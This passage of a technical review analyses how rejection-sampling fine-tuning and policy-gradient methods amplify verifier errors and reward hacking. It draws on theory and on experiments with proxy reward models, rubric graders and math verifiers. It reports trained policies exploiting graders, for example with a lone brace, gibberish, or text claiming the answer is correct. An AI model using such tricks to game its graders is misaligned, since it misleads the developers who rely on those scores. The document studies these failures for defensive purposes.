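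| Acceptance rate | REINFORCE | RFT, fixed weight per prompt | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.5% | 1 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

If the developer instead keeps every accepted response and weights them equally, prompts with more accepted responses get more weight. This cancels the factor $1/p$, and the first step matches REINFORCE across the whole training set. The number of draws also limits the RFT weights. With 16 draws per prompt, the weight at a 1% acceptance rate is about 15 rather than 100, because most batches of 16 contain no accepted response. Even so, RFT with a fixed weight per prompt puts more weight than GRPO on the prompts where accepted errors are most concentrated.

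Davis and Recht's algebra for correct answers also applies to accepted ones. All three objectives reach their maximum when the verifier accepts everything the model writes. None of them depends on the share of accepted responses that are correct, so the path training takes to the maximum determines that share.

### Two accepted responses on one prompt

Suppose that on one prompt the policy writes a correct response 10% of the time, an accepted error 5% of the time, and a rejected response otherwise. A policy that exactly imitates the accepted responses is correct two thirds of the time and writes the accepted error one third of the time. The verifier now accepts everything the policy writes, so further rounds of sampling and filtering leave the distribution unchanged.

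That result assumes an unlimited sample. With a finite one, the shares change randomly from round to round. If a round trained on only four accepted responses, there would be a 20% chance that all four were correct and a 1% chance that all four were errors. If the policy imitated those responses exactly, either outcome would be permanent, because the policy would never write the missing response again.

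A plain policy gradient behaves differently. Consider the simplest possible policy, a softmax with one adjustable number (a logit) for each response and no KL penalty. For two accepted responses $a$ and $b$, with $\tau$ standing for training time, exact gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (1-p)(\pi_a - \pi_b).$$

The more common response gains on the rarer one, although both earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this equation. They trace the effect to sampling frequency, since the response the policy draws more often receives more of the reinforcement. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same tendency in a model of GRPO, where the correct response with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the other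 correct ones.

Solving the equation for the example, with each group treated as a single response, gives the following path.

| Acceptance rate | Commoner accepted response | Rarer accepted response |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (start) | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 90% | 79% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

When the correct response starts out more common than the accepted error, the policy gradient does better than exact imitation, which stops at 67% correct. If the starting shares are reversed, so that the accepted error begins at 10% and the correct response at 5%, the table still applies with the roles swapped. Under the policy gradient, accuracy then rises from 5% to about 13% and falls back to 4% while the acceptance rate keeps climbing. Exact imitation from the same start reaches 33% correct and stays there.

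The outcome depends on the probability of each individual response. Suppose ten different correct solutions each have a probability of 1%, while the accepted error is always the same trick, with a probability of 5%. Correct responses are twice as common as accepted errors overall, but the trick is the most common single response. The trick's share of accepted responses then rises from 33% to 65% by the time the verifier accepts 90% of responses, and to 85% at 99%. An error that exploits the verifier in one standard way therefore has an advantage over correct work that takes many forms. Real networks share weights between similar responses, which could strengthen or weaken this effect.

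On a single prompt, RFT with small steps and constantly refreshed samples follows the same path as REINFORCE at a different speed, because their gradients differ by a positive factor. Exact imitation ends elsewhere because it keeps training on one fixed batch, so the example does not show a general difference between RFT and reinforcement learning. Under the supervised loss, each step changes a response's logit in proportion to its share of the accepted batch minus its current probability. Early steps favour the more common response, and later steps on the same batch undo this until the policy matches the data. An actual RFT run makes a few passes over each batch, so it falls somewhere between these cases.

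### KL penalties and the odds between accepted responses

A KL penalty can also preserve the original odds. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

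With pass-or-fail rewards, the policy that maximizes reward minus the penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so two accepted responses keep the odds they had under the reference. In the example, this optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ is 38% correct, 19% accepted errors and 43% rejected. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is within a tenth of a percentage point of 67% correct and 33% accepted errors. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the distribution that exact imitation produces. With no penalty, any distribution over accepted responses earns full reward, and the one the policy reaches depends on the path it takes during training.

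Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the policy that GRPO would reach in each iteration if it solved its penalized objective exactly and without clipping. Each iteration uses the previous policy's acceptance rate to recompute how strongly to favour accepted responses, but always reweights the same reference policy, so the odds of a correct response relative to an accepted error stay the same however many iterations are run. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the acceptance rate in the example rises to almost 100% under Mroueh's formula, but one third of the output is still wrong.

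Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, provided the objective remains expected return. But adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the penalized optimum keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses. Their claim that a penalty only opposes the pull towards one outcome and needs careful tuning is better supported. In a two-dimensional grid task with four equally rewarded regions, they found that GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Equally rewarded responses diverge more slowly than the exponential rate they describe, because the factor $1-p$ shrinks as the verifier accepts more responses. In the example above, the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time.

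*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty determines the family of target distributions. In either direction, though, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between outputs with equal rewards.

Keeping the odds is useful only if the reference favours correct responses. Methods that deliberately even out the odds risk raising the share of accepted errors. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group, so that the policy learns to produce each outcome in proportion to its reward. In their tests this restored variety. In the example, however, it would raise the accepted error's share from one third to one half, equal to that of the correct response.

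### Random errors wash out and systematic ones stay

These calculations all assume systematic errors, but random errors behave differently over repeated rounds. If the verifier errs independently each time it grades an answer, every round of filtering and exact imitation multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $t/f$, the verifier's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate.

In the example, the verifier passes all correct responses and 5 of every 90 wrong ones, so $t/f$ is 18. If a verifier had the same rates but made its mistakes at random, precision would be the same in the first round and would keep improving in later rounds.

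| Round | Correct, random errors | Correct, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 67% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 67% |

Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for GRPO. Write $b$ for the probability of a wrong response, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the reward. In their simplified model,

$$\frac{db}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2.$$

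Whenever $t$ exceeds $f$, wrong responses die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. When the two rates are equal, the share of wrong responses doesn't change systematically, and when $f$ is larger, wrong responses take over. In GRPO training on Python problems with artificially added errors, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about this point. The model also implies that false negatives slow the final stage more than false positives do. If the verifier never rejects correct work, the remaining error eventually falls as the inverse square of training time. Otherwise, it falls only as the inverse of training time.

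Imitation has the same threshold, since $t/f$ is above one exactly when $t - f$ is above zero. Random error therefore gives little reason to prefer either method in the long run.

This result does not apply to a systematic flaw, because $f$ does not stay constant. Filtering leaves only the wrong responses that the verifier accepts, so in the example $f$ rises from 5.6% before the first round to 100% after it. The difference $t - f$ then falls to zero and improvement stops. Rad and colleagues allow for rates that change during training, but note that their equation then gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

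Many verifiers lie between the two extremes. A judge might pass ordinary correct solutions 95% of the time and a particular wrong solution 80% of the time. Each round of imitation would multiply the odds against the wrong solution by about 1.19, so four rounds would roughly double them.

### The selection cap over several rounds

One round of best-of-$n$ makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, but this limit grows exponentially with repeated rounds. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to reproduce best-of-$n$ selection, points out that taking the best of $n$ from a policy that already imitates best-of-$n$ is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ from the original. After $k$ rounds the result is best-of-$n^k$. *BOND* uses this to get the effect of a very large $n$ by repeating a step that needs only two samples per prompt.

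The same arithmetic applies to a trick that outscores every honest response. If the starting policy produces the trick once in a million responses and each round trains the policy to match best-of-16 sampling exactly, the trick's probability grows as follows.

| Rounds | Cap on amplification | Probability of the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
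| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

By the fifth round the cap exceeds one million and no longer rules anything out. The safety of a single round of selection therefore does not extend to expert iteration with a graded score. Quantilizers have the same limitation, because five rounds of imitating a 0.1-quantilizer raise the cap to 100,000.

In practice the growth would be less smooth. A developer who draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts has about a 15% chance of seeing, in the first round, a trick that appears in one in a million responses. If one response did use the trick and was selected, the trick would make up one in 10,000 of the selected responses, a hundredfold increase in a single round.

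Pass-or-fail verifiers are less exposed to this compounding. The first round multiplies the probability of each accepted response by $1/p$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate. If the verifier always gives the same response the same verdict, and the model imitates the accepted responses exactly, then every later sample passes and further rounds change nothing. In the example with 15% acceptance, a one-in-a-million trick would rise to about 6.7 in a million and stay there. This limit holds only if other responses also pass. If the trick is the only response to a prompt that passes, a single round makes it the entire training set for that prompt.

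### When the error share grows

The softmax example gives each response its own logit, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that accounts for shared weights. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) means training on automatic verdicts. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, that its verdicts never change, and that training follows gradient flow, an idealization in which the weights move continuously along the exact gradient of the acceptance rate.

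Call the correct responses $G$, the accepted errors $H$ and the rejected responses $N$. For each group, let $s$ with the matching subscript be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. This is the direction in which a change of weights raises that group's log-probability fastest. If $q$ is the error share, Moya and colleagues show that

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

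The error share grows exactly when the sum in the square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias, and it is never negative. Accepted errors supply a share $q$ of the reinforcement, so training on them pushes the model towards producing more of them, and this push strengthens as they become more common.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose most rejected programs ignore the worked examples in the prompt. Learning to use those examples would make correct programs more likely, but it might increase the likelihood of programs that hard-code the example answers even more. Leakage would then be positive, and the error share would grow no matter how small it was. If leakage is negative, the error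 share can still grow once $q$ is large enough for the bias to outweigh the leakage.

For the softmax with one correct response and one accepted error, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the error's share of accepted responses grows only when it is above half. With ten equally likely correct solutions and one trick, the same formula gives a threshold of one in eleven, or about 9%, which is why the trick came to dominate in the earlier example even though it began at only a third of accepted responses.

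Accuracy can rise even as the error share grows, if the acceptance rate rises fast enough to increase correct responses as well. Moya and colleagues prove that accuracy falls while reward rises exactly when the loss from the changing mix exceeds the gain from higher acceptance. In the reversed softmax example, this happens once the acceptance rate passes about 70%. The condition is also local, because the gradients change as the model learns, so growth in the error share at one moment does not guarantee growth later.

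Moya and colleagues tested the prediction by training the small language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. The initial supervised training used equal numbers of correct solutions and copied hints, plus some rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the policy began by producing correct solutions and copied hints equally often, as in its training data, exact imitation would have left about half of its accepted responses correct. The simple softmax model would also have predicted that the two remained equally common. The result suggests that the network's shared weights favoured copying the hint, though Moya and colleagues did not run RFT on this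 task.

The growth condition applies only partly to imitation. On one prompt, a first small RFT step on fresh samples has the same direction as the gradient flow. The same is true on many prompts if every accepted response has equal weight. In these cases, the sign of the bracket indicates whether the step raises the error share. Giving each prompt a fixed total weight changes the direction and can change the sign. The proof does not cover several passes over a fixed batch, and under exact imitation the error share on a prompt does not change. Moya and colleagues also note that the proof does not cover the finite steps, Adam optimizer and KL penalties of real reinforcement learning.

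### What the verifier's verdicts cannot reveal

Another group of results in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* applies equally to imitation. The garden problem could have two versions, one that counts any solution ending in 18 as correct and one that also requires the right method. The verifier checks only for 18 in both.

If training on both versions starts from the same model with the same random choices, the first prompts, responses and verdicts are identical. The training procedure uses nothing else, so it makes the same update in both versions, and the next responses are identical too. By induction, the two training records never differ. An alarm that uses only these records must therefore sound in both versions or in neither. More generally, its chance of detecting accepted errors when they exist equals its chance of a false alarm when they don't.

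Knowing that some errors exist does not help to locate them. Moya and colleagues take any assignment of correct and wrong labels to the accepted responses and swap all the labels. Both assignments fit the verdicts, but any guess about a particular response is right under one and wrong under the other. Likewise, an adjustment that reduces accepted errors without reducing correct responses under one assignment reduces correct responses without reducing errors under the other, so no rule based on the verdicts alone can guarantee success under both.

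The detection and identification proofs require only that the training procedure be fixed and receive no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. RFT, expert iteration, a rising score threshold and a cap on samples per prompt all meet this condition. Moya and colleagues state the result on control for gradient flow with an added correction, but the swap also works for a whole round of imitation. Neither kind of training can detect from the verdicts alone that the verifier is wrong.

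The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible task, but they do not imply that every monitor fails. For example, someone who knows that area is length times width can read the garden solutions and reject the perimeter method. That rejection adds information that the verdicts lack.

A KL penalty supplies no such information, but it does limit how far the policy can move. Moya and colleagues derive a bound on how much the probability of accepted errors can change. For a policy that starts at the reference with acceptance rate $p_0$, the bound is $\sqrt{(1-p_0)/(2\beta)}$. With $p_0 = 15\%$ and $\beta = 0.04$, the bound is 3.3, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. At this acceptance rate, the bound falls below 1 only when $\beta$ is above 0.43.

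Audits, which check accepted responses against the true answer, can identify errors that the verifier missed. Moya and colleagues added a correction to GRPO that lowers the probability of errors found this way. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses raised final accuracy on the digit task from 2.2% to 95.2%. In RFT, a developer could delete the errors that an audit finds. If each round audited a random quarter of the accepted responses, the ratio of errors to correct responses among them would fall by a quarter per round. In the example with a 33% error share, four rounds of exact imitation would reduce that share to 14%.

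### Useless steps inside accepted responses

The discussion so far has treated each response as entirely right or wrong, but a long solution can reach the right answer and still contain an invalid or pointless step. In the garden problem, a model might add the two side lengths, ignore the sum, and then multiply the lengths. Abdulsalam and colleagues call such steps passengers and argue that RFT is more likely than GRPO to learn them.

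Their argument counts how often a step appears in a group of $G$ responses to one prompt. Let $n$ of the responses pass. Let $k^+$ be the number of passing responses that contain the step and $k^-$ the number of failing ones that do. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all responses that contain the step gives a total proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

GRPO therefore reinforces steps that are more common in successes than in failures and suppresses steps that are more common in failures. In RFT, a step appears in a fraction $k^+/n$ of the training examples, regardless of how often it appears in failures.

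Suppose four of eight responses pass, and the pointless addition appears in one of the four successes and three of the four failures. The GRPO total is proportional to $1/4 - 3/4$, which is negative, so the update discourages the addition. RFT trains only on the successes, a quarter of which contain the addition, so it imitates the addition along with the useful steps.

RFT and GRPO differ less here than they seem to. The step appeared in 50% of all responses but only 25% of the RFT data, so a model that copies that data exactly will use the step less often. In general, exact imitation moves a step's frequency in the same direction as the GRPO total, which agrees with the gradient identity that Abdulsalam and colleagues derive in the same appendix. The methods diverge when training continues for many updates on few samples. RFT then moves the step's frequency to 25% and holds it there, while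 GRPO keeps lowering it as long as the step appears more often in failures than in successes in new groups.

Small groups limit GRPO as well. If only one of eight responses passes, and the step appears in that response and in five of the seven failures, the step's total advantage is proportional to $1 - 5/7$, which is positive. GRPO therefore reinforces the step because of one lucky success. It needs more groups to reveal the step's association with failure, whereas RFT may already have memorized the one accepted solution.

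The argument also doesn't apply to systematic tricks. A method that passes every time it appears has $k^- = 0$, so comparing it with failures always favours it. Negative examples help against bad steps that often lead to rejection, but the most damaging accepted errors never lead to rejection.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the predicted pattern in an artificial symbol-rewriting task where a program could check every step. RFT produced many more invalid steps than GRPO. On mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which also trains only on accepted responses, was competitive with GRPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts on which every response fails, not to normalizing rewards. The two findings are compatible if the mathematics study measured final-answer accuracy and the symbol-rewriting study measured the validity of each step, since a pointless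 step does not lower the final-answer score of a solution that ends correctly.

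## Experiments with learned graders and a known true score

To measure reward hacking, researchers need a true score to compare with the proxy. If the goal is to satisfy human readers, the true score has to come from human ratings, and a single curve can require many thousands of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They defined its scores as the true reward, so scoring any response cost almost nothing.

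### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses from a GPT-3 policy, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized against each proxy separately with best-of-n selection and PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.

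One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, and with 30,000 draws the top answer was a sensible one about potholes. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of draws increased.

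Two simple curves describe this rise and fall. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in average gold score. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

Gao and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the true score improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly the proxy's flaws then lower it. They found the curves by trial and error rather than deriving them, and the second cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

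The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero, which is at $d = a/(2b)$, with height $a^2/(4b)$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws by the usual best-of-n formula. The gold score there is one standard deviation above its starting average. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ with height $bd$. With $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.2$, also invented, the peak height is 1.15 at a KL divergence of about 33 nats.

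| KL divergence (nats) | Draws for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | about 147 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 33 | out of reach | – | 1.15 |

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so the true score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also similar. Gao and colleagues caution that these trends may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a grader.

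Random noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average true score is then

$$s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the true score rises half as fast as the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may learn that longer ones are better and keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

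### Comparing the methods by KL divergence and by proxy score

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and its true score started falling at a higher divergence. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO builds each update on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

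This difference does not show that either method is safer, because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, not just those that exploit the grader. A model that learned to open each answer with a different greeting would move away from its starting policy without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change could exploit the grader and add little KL divergence. The invented example seems to favour reinforcement learning because it is still improving at 9 nats, when best-of-n is past its peak, and seems to count against it because it has to move much further from the starting policy to reach its own peak. Both readings mistakenly treat KL divergence as a measure of how strongly a method has optimised against the grader. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare different methods.

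The proxy score is a better basis for comparison because both methods optimize it. When gold score was plotted against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. At first PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak, so a developer who stopped at the peak would do better with PPO. This result gives little support to the idea that selection is inherently safer, though it comes from one family of models and mostly default PPO settings.

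In this experiment, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

Another limitation is that the gold model and the proxies are the same kind of network, so they may share some mistakes. A response that both score too highly counts as a true improvement. The experiment therefore measures how far a small proxy departs from the large gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

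### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons, and any one prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. They prove that no policy within a KL budget of $K$ nats can improve the average true reward by more than

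$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first term in the minimum limits how far the policy can move towards good responses. The second reflects the small number of responses the developer has information about. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With $M = 100{,}000$ and $p = 1\%$, the second term is 7.6 nats, which corresponds to about 5,400 draws in best-of-n. Increasing the KL budget beyond 7.6 nats therefore does not raise the limit.

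This agrees with the early part of the older best-of-n curve, where the true score rises with the square root of KL divergence. To show that the limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, equal to the average true reward given all the comparison data. Under this proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward, so stronger optimization never lowers the true reward. The theory therefore predicts a rise and then a plateau, and the later decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that fall short of this ideal.

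A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3%. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 99.0%, and did slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong. The tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ more clearly for the two larger proxies. With either logarithmic curve, returns to data diminish quickly. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

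The same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 samples exponentially by proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But they did not train a policy, so the agreement does not show that a policy-gradient run would behave like best-of-n. The upper limit applies to any policy that meets their assumptions, however it was trained, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

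### Ensembles of reward models

Several imperfect proxies can be harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The third rule is

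$$R = \bar{r} - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the five scores and $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is their variance.

Suppose five proxies give a nonsensical answer scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and all give an honest answer 0.38. The nonsensical answer has the higher average, 0.40, because one proxy badly overrates it. The honest answer wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, which is 0.2 for the nonsensical answer. It also wins under the disagreement penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which lowers the nonsensical answer's score to about 0.37.

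In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members eliminated the decline in gold score. Averaging the scores did not always eliminate it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Compared with a single proxy, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the same two rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, they needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, which lowered the final score. These results don't establish that policy gradients exploit flaws that selection misses, because PPO also had more opportunity to exploit them. Best-of-n stopped at about 8 nats, while some PPO runs went past 150. KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the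 two methods, but the gap leaves open whether best-of-n would also have declined under stronger selection.

Ensembles catch only the mistakes on which their members disagree. The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they could all overrate the same kind of answer, in which case even the lowest of their scores would be too high.

### From selected answers to trained models

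These best-of-n experiments all select answers without training on them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also trains the model on the selected answers, which could make the outcome better or worse. A model that imitates those answers imperfectly may exploit the grader less often than they do, but generalization or repeated rounds can make an exploit more common than a single round of selection could. The gold-score curves for best-of-n are therefore only indirect evidence about training on selected answers.

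The ReST translation experiment by Gulcehre and colleagues provides more direct evidence. A second round of imitation raised the reward-model score, but human raters preferred versions with only one round. However, the experiment did not trace a full curve.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses no policy gradient, and it can train on a fixed set of answer pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied DPO and two related methods on a summarization task, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with human-written ones served as the true score. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With loose KL constraints, performance peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.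 The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The shape of the curve therefore does not reliably identify the kind of optimization that produced it. The results also show that overoptimization can occur without a policy gradient or fresh samples. They do not settle whether the same is true of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because the methods tested also make rejected answers less likely, whereas plain imitation ignores those answers.

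### Rubrics and the models that apply them

More recent graders are often language models that check a response against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with two graders. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both fields.

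Mahmoud and colleagues then tracked what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader and subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Weak, medical | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
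| Strong, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even the first figures are much higher than the graders' ordinary error rates. The weak grader, for example, wrongly credited a criterion in about 10% of its judgments of the untrained model's answers to medical questions. New credits come from criteria the model had just been failing, so precision is low for the same reason as on hard prompts.

The weak grader's reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. A typical grading mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements, such as naming a drug and explaining its risks, when the answer met only one. Mistakes became more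 frequent during training but their mix hardly changed, which suggests that the policy was exploiting existing weaknesses more often, not discovering new kinds.

The rubrics caused a second problem, which better grading did not solve. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when using the rubric. When judging overall quality without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out, so a long answer with some false claims can score higher than a short, accurate one.

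A filter that kept the highest-scoring answers would use the same grades and favour the same long answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model by imitation, so their results do not show whether such a model's exploitation rate would have risen as steeply. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel may miss some of the same flaws as the graders.

### Accuracy does not guarantee resistance

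Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found a case where choosing the most accurate grader fails, although the rubric study might suggest doing so. They tested programs that check mathematical answers. When these programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, such as an angle in degrees when the reference answer was in radians. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every rejected answer.

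With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model in this role, the policy trained with GRPO averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when the program was the only verifier. Huang and colleagues then used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to improve the small verifier's judgments. On a fixed test set of difficult cases, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

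The improved verifier did worse in training. After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped, but the rate of answers GPT-4o judged correct did not. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these as correct. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. Reward and correctness did not diverge this way with the original small model. The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 58.1%, so stopping there would have sacrificed almost no accuracy.

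Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. One kind began with a phrase asserting that the answer was correct. The small verifier wrongly accepted such answers 22% of the time before fine-tuning and 35% afterwards. General-verifier, the most accurate overall on the fixed test set, accepted them 22% of the time. xVerify-0.5B was less accurate but almost never accepted any of the six kinds reported in the main comparison. It gives its verdict without first writing out reasoning, which leaves less for a deceptive answer to disrupt.

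The mismatch arises because a test set contains the kinds of answers that models normally write, while an optimized policy can move towards answers that no one thought to include. The strong grader in the rubric study was more accurate and harder to exploit, but it was also a much larger model. Accuracy may therefore correlate with resistance to exploitation across very different graders but fail to predict it when a developer fine-tunes one small model.

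A single round of selection should also protect best against this kind of flaw. A normal policy very rarely answers a mathematics problem with one brace, so few such answers would reach the training set. Huang and colleagues did not test this, and their deceptive phrases might be more common in ordinary answers than a lone brace.

### Models that grade themselves

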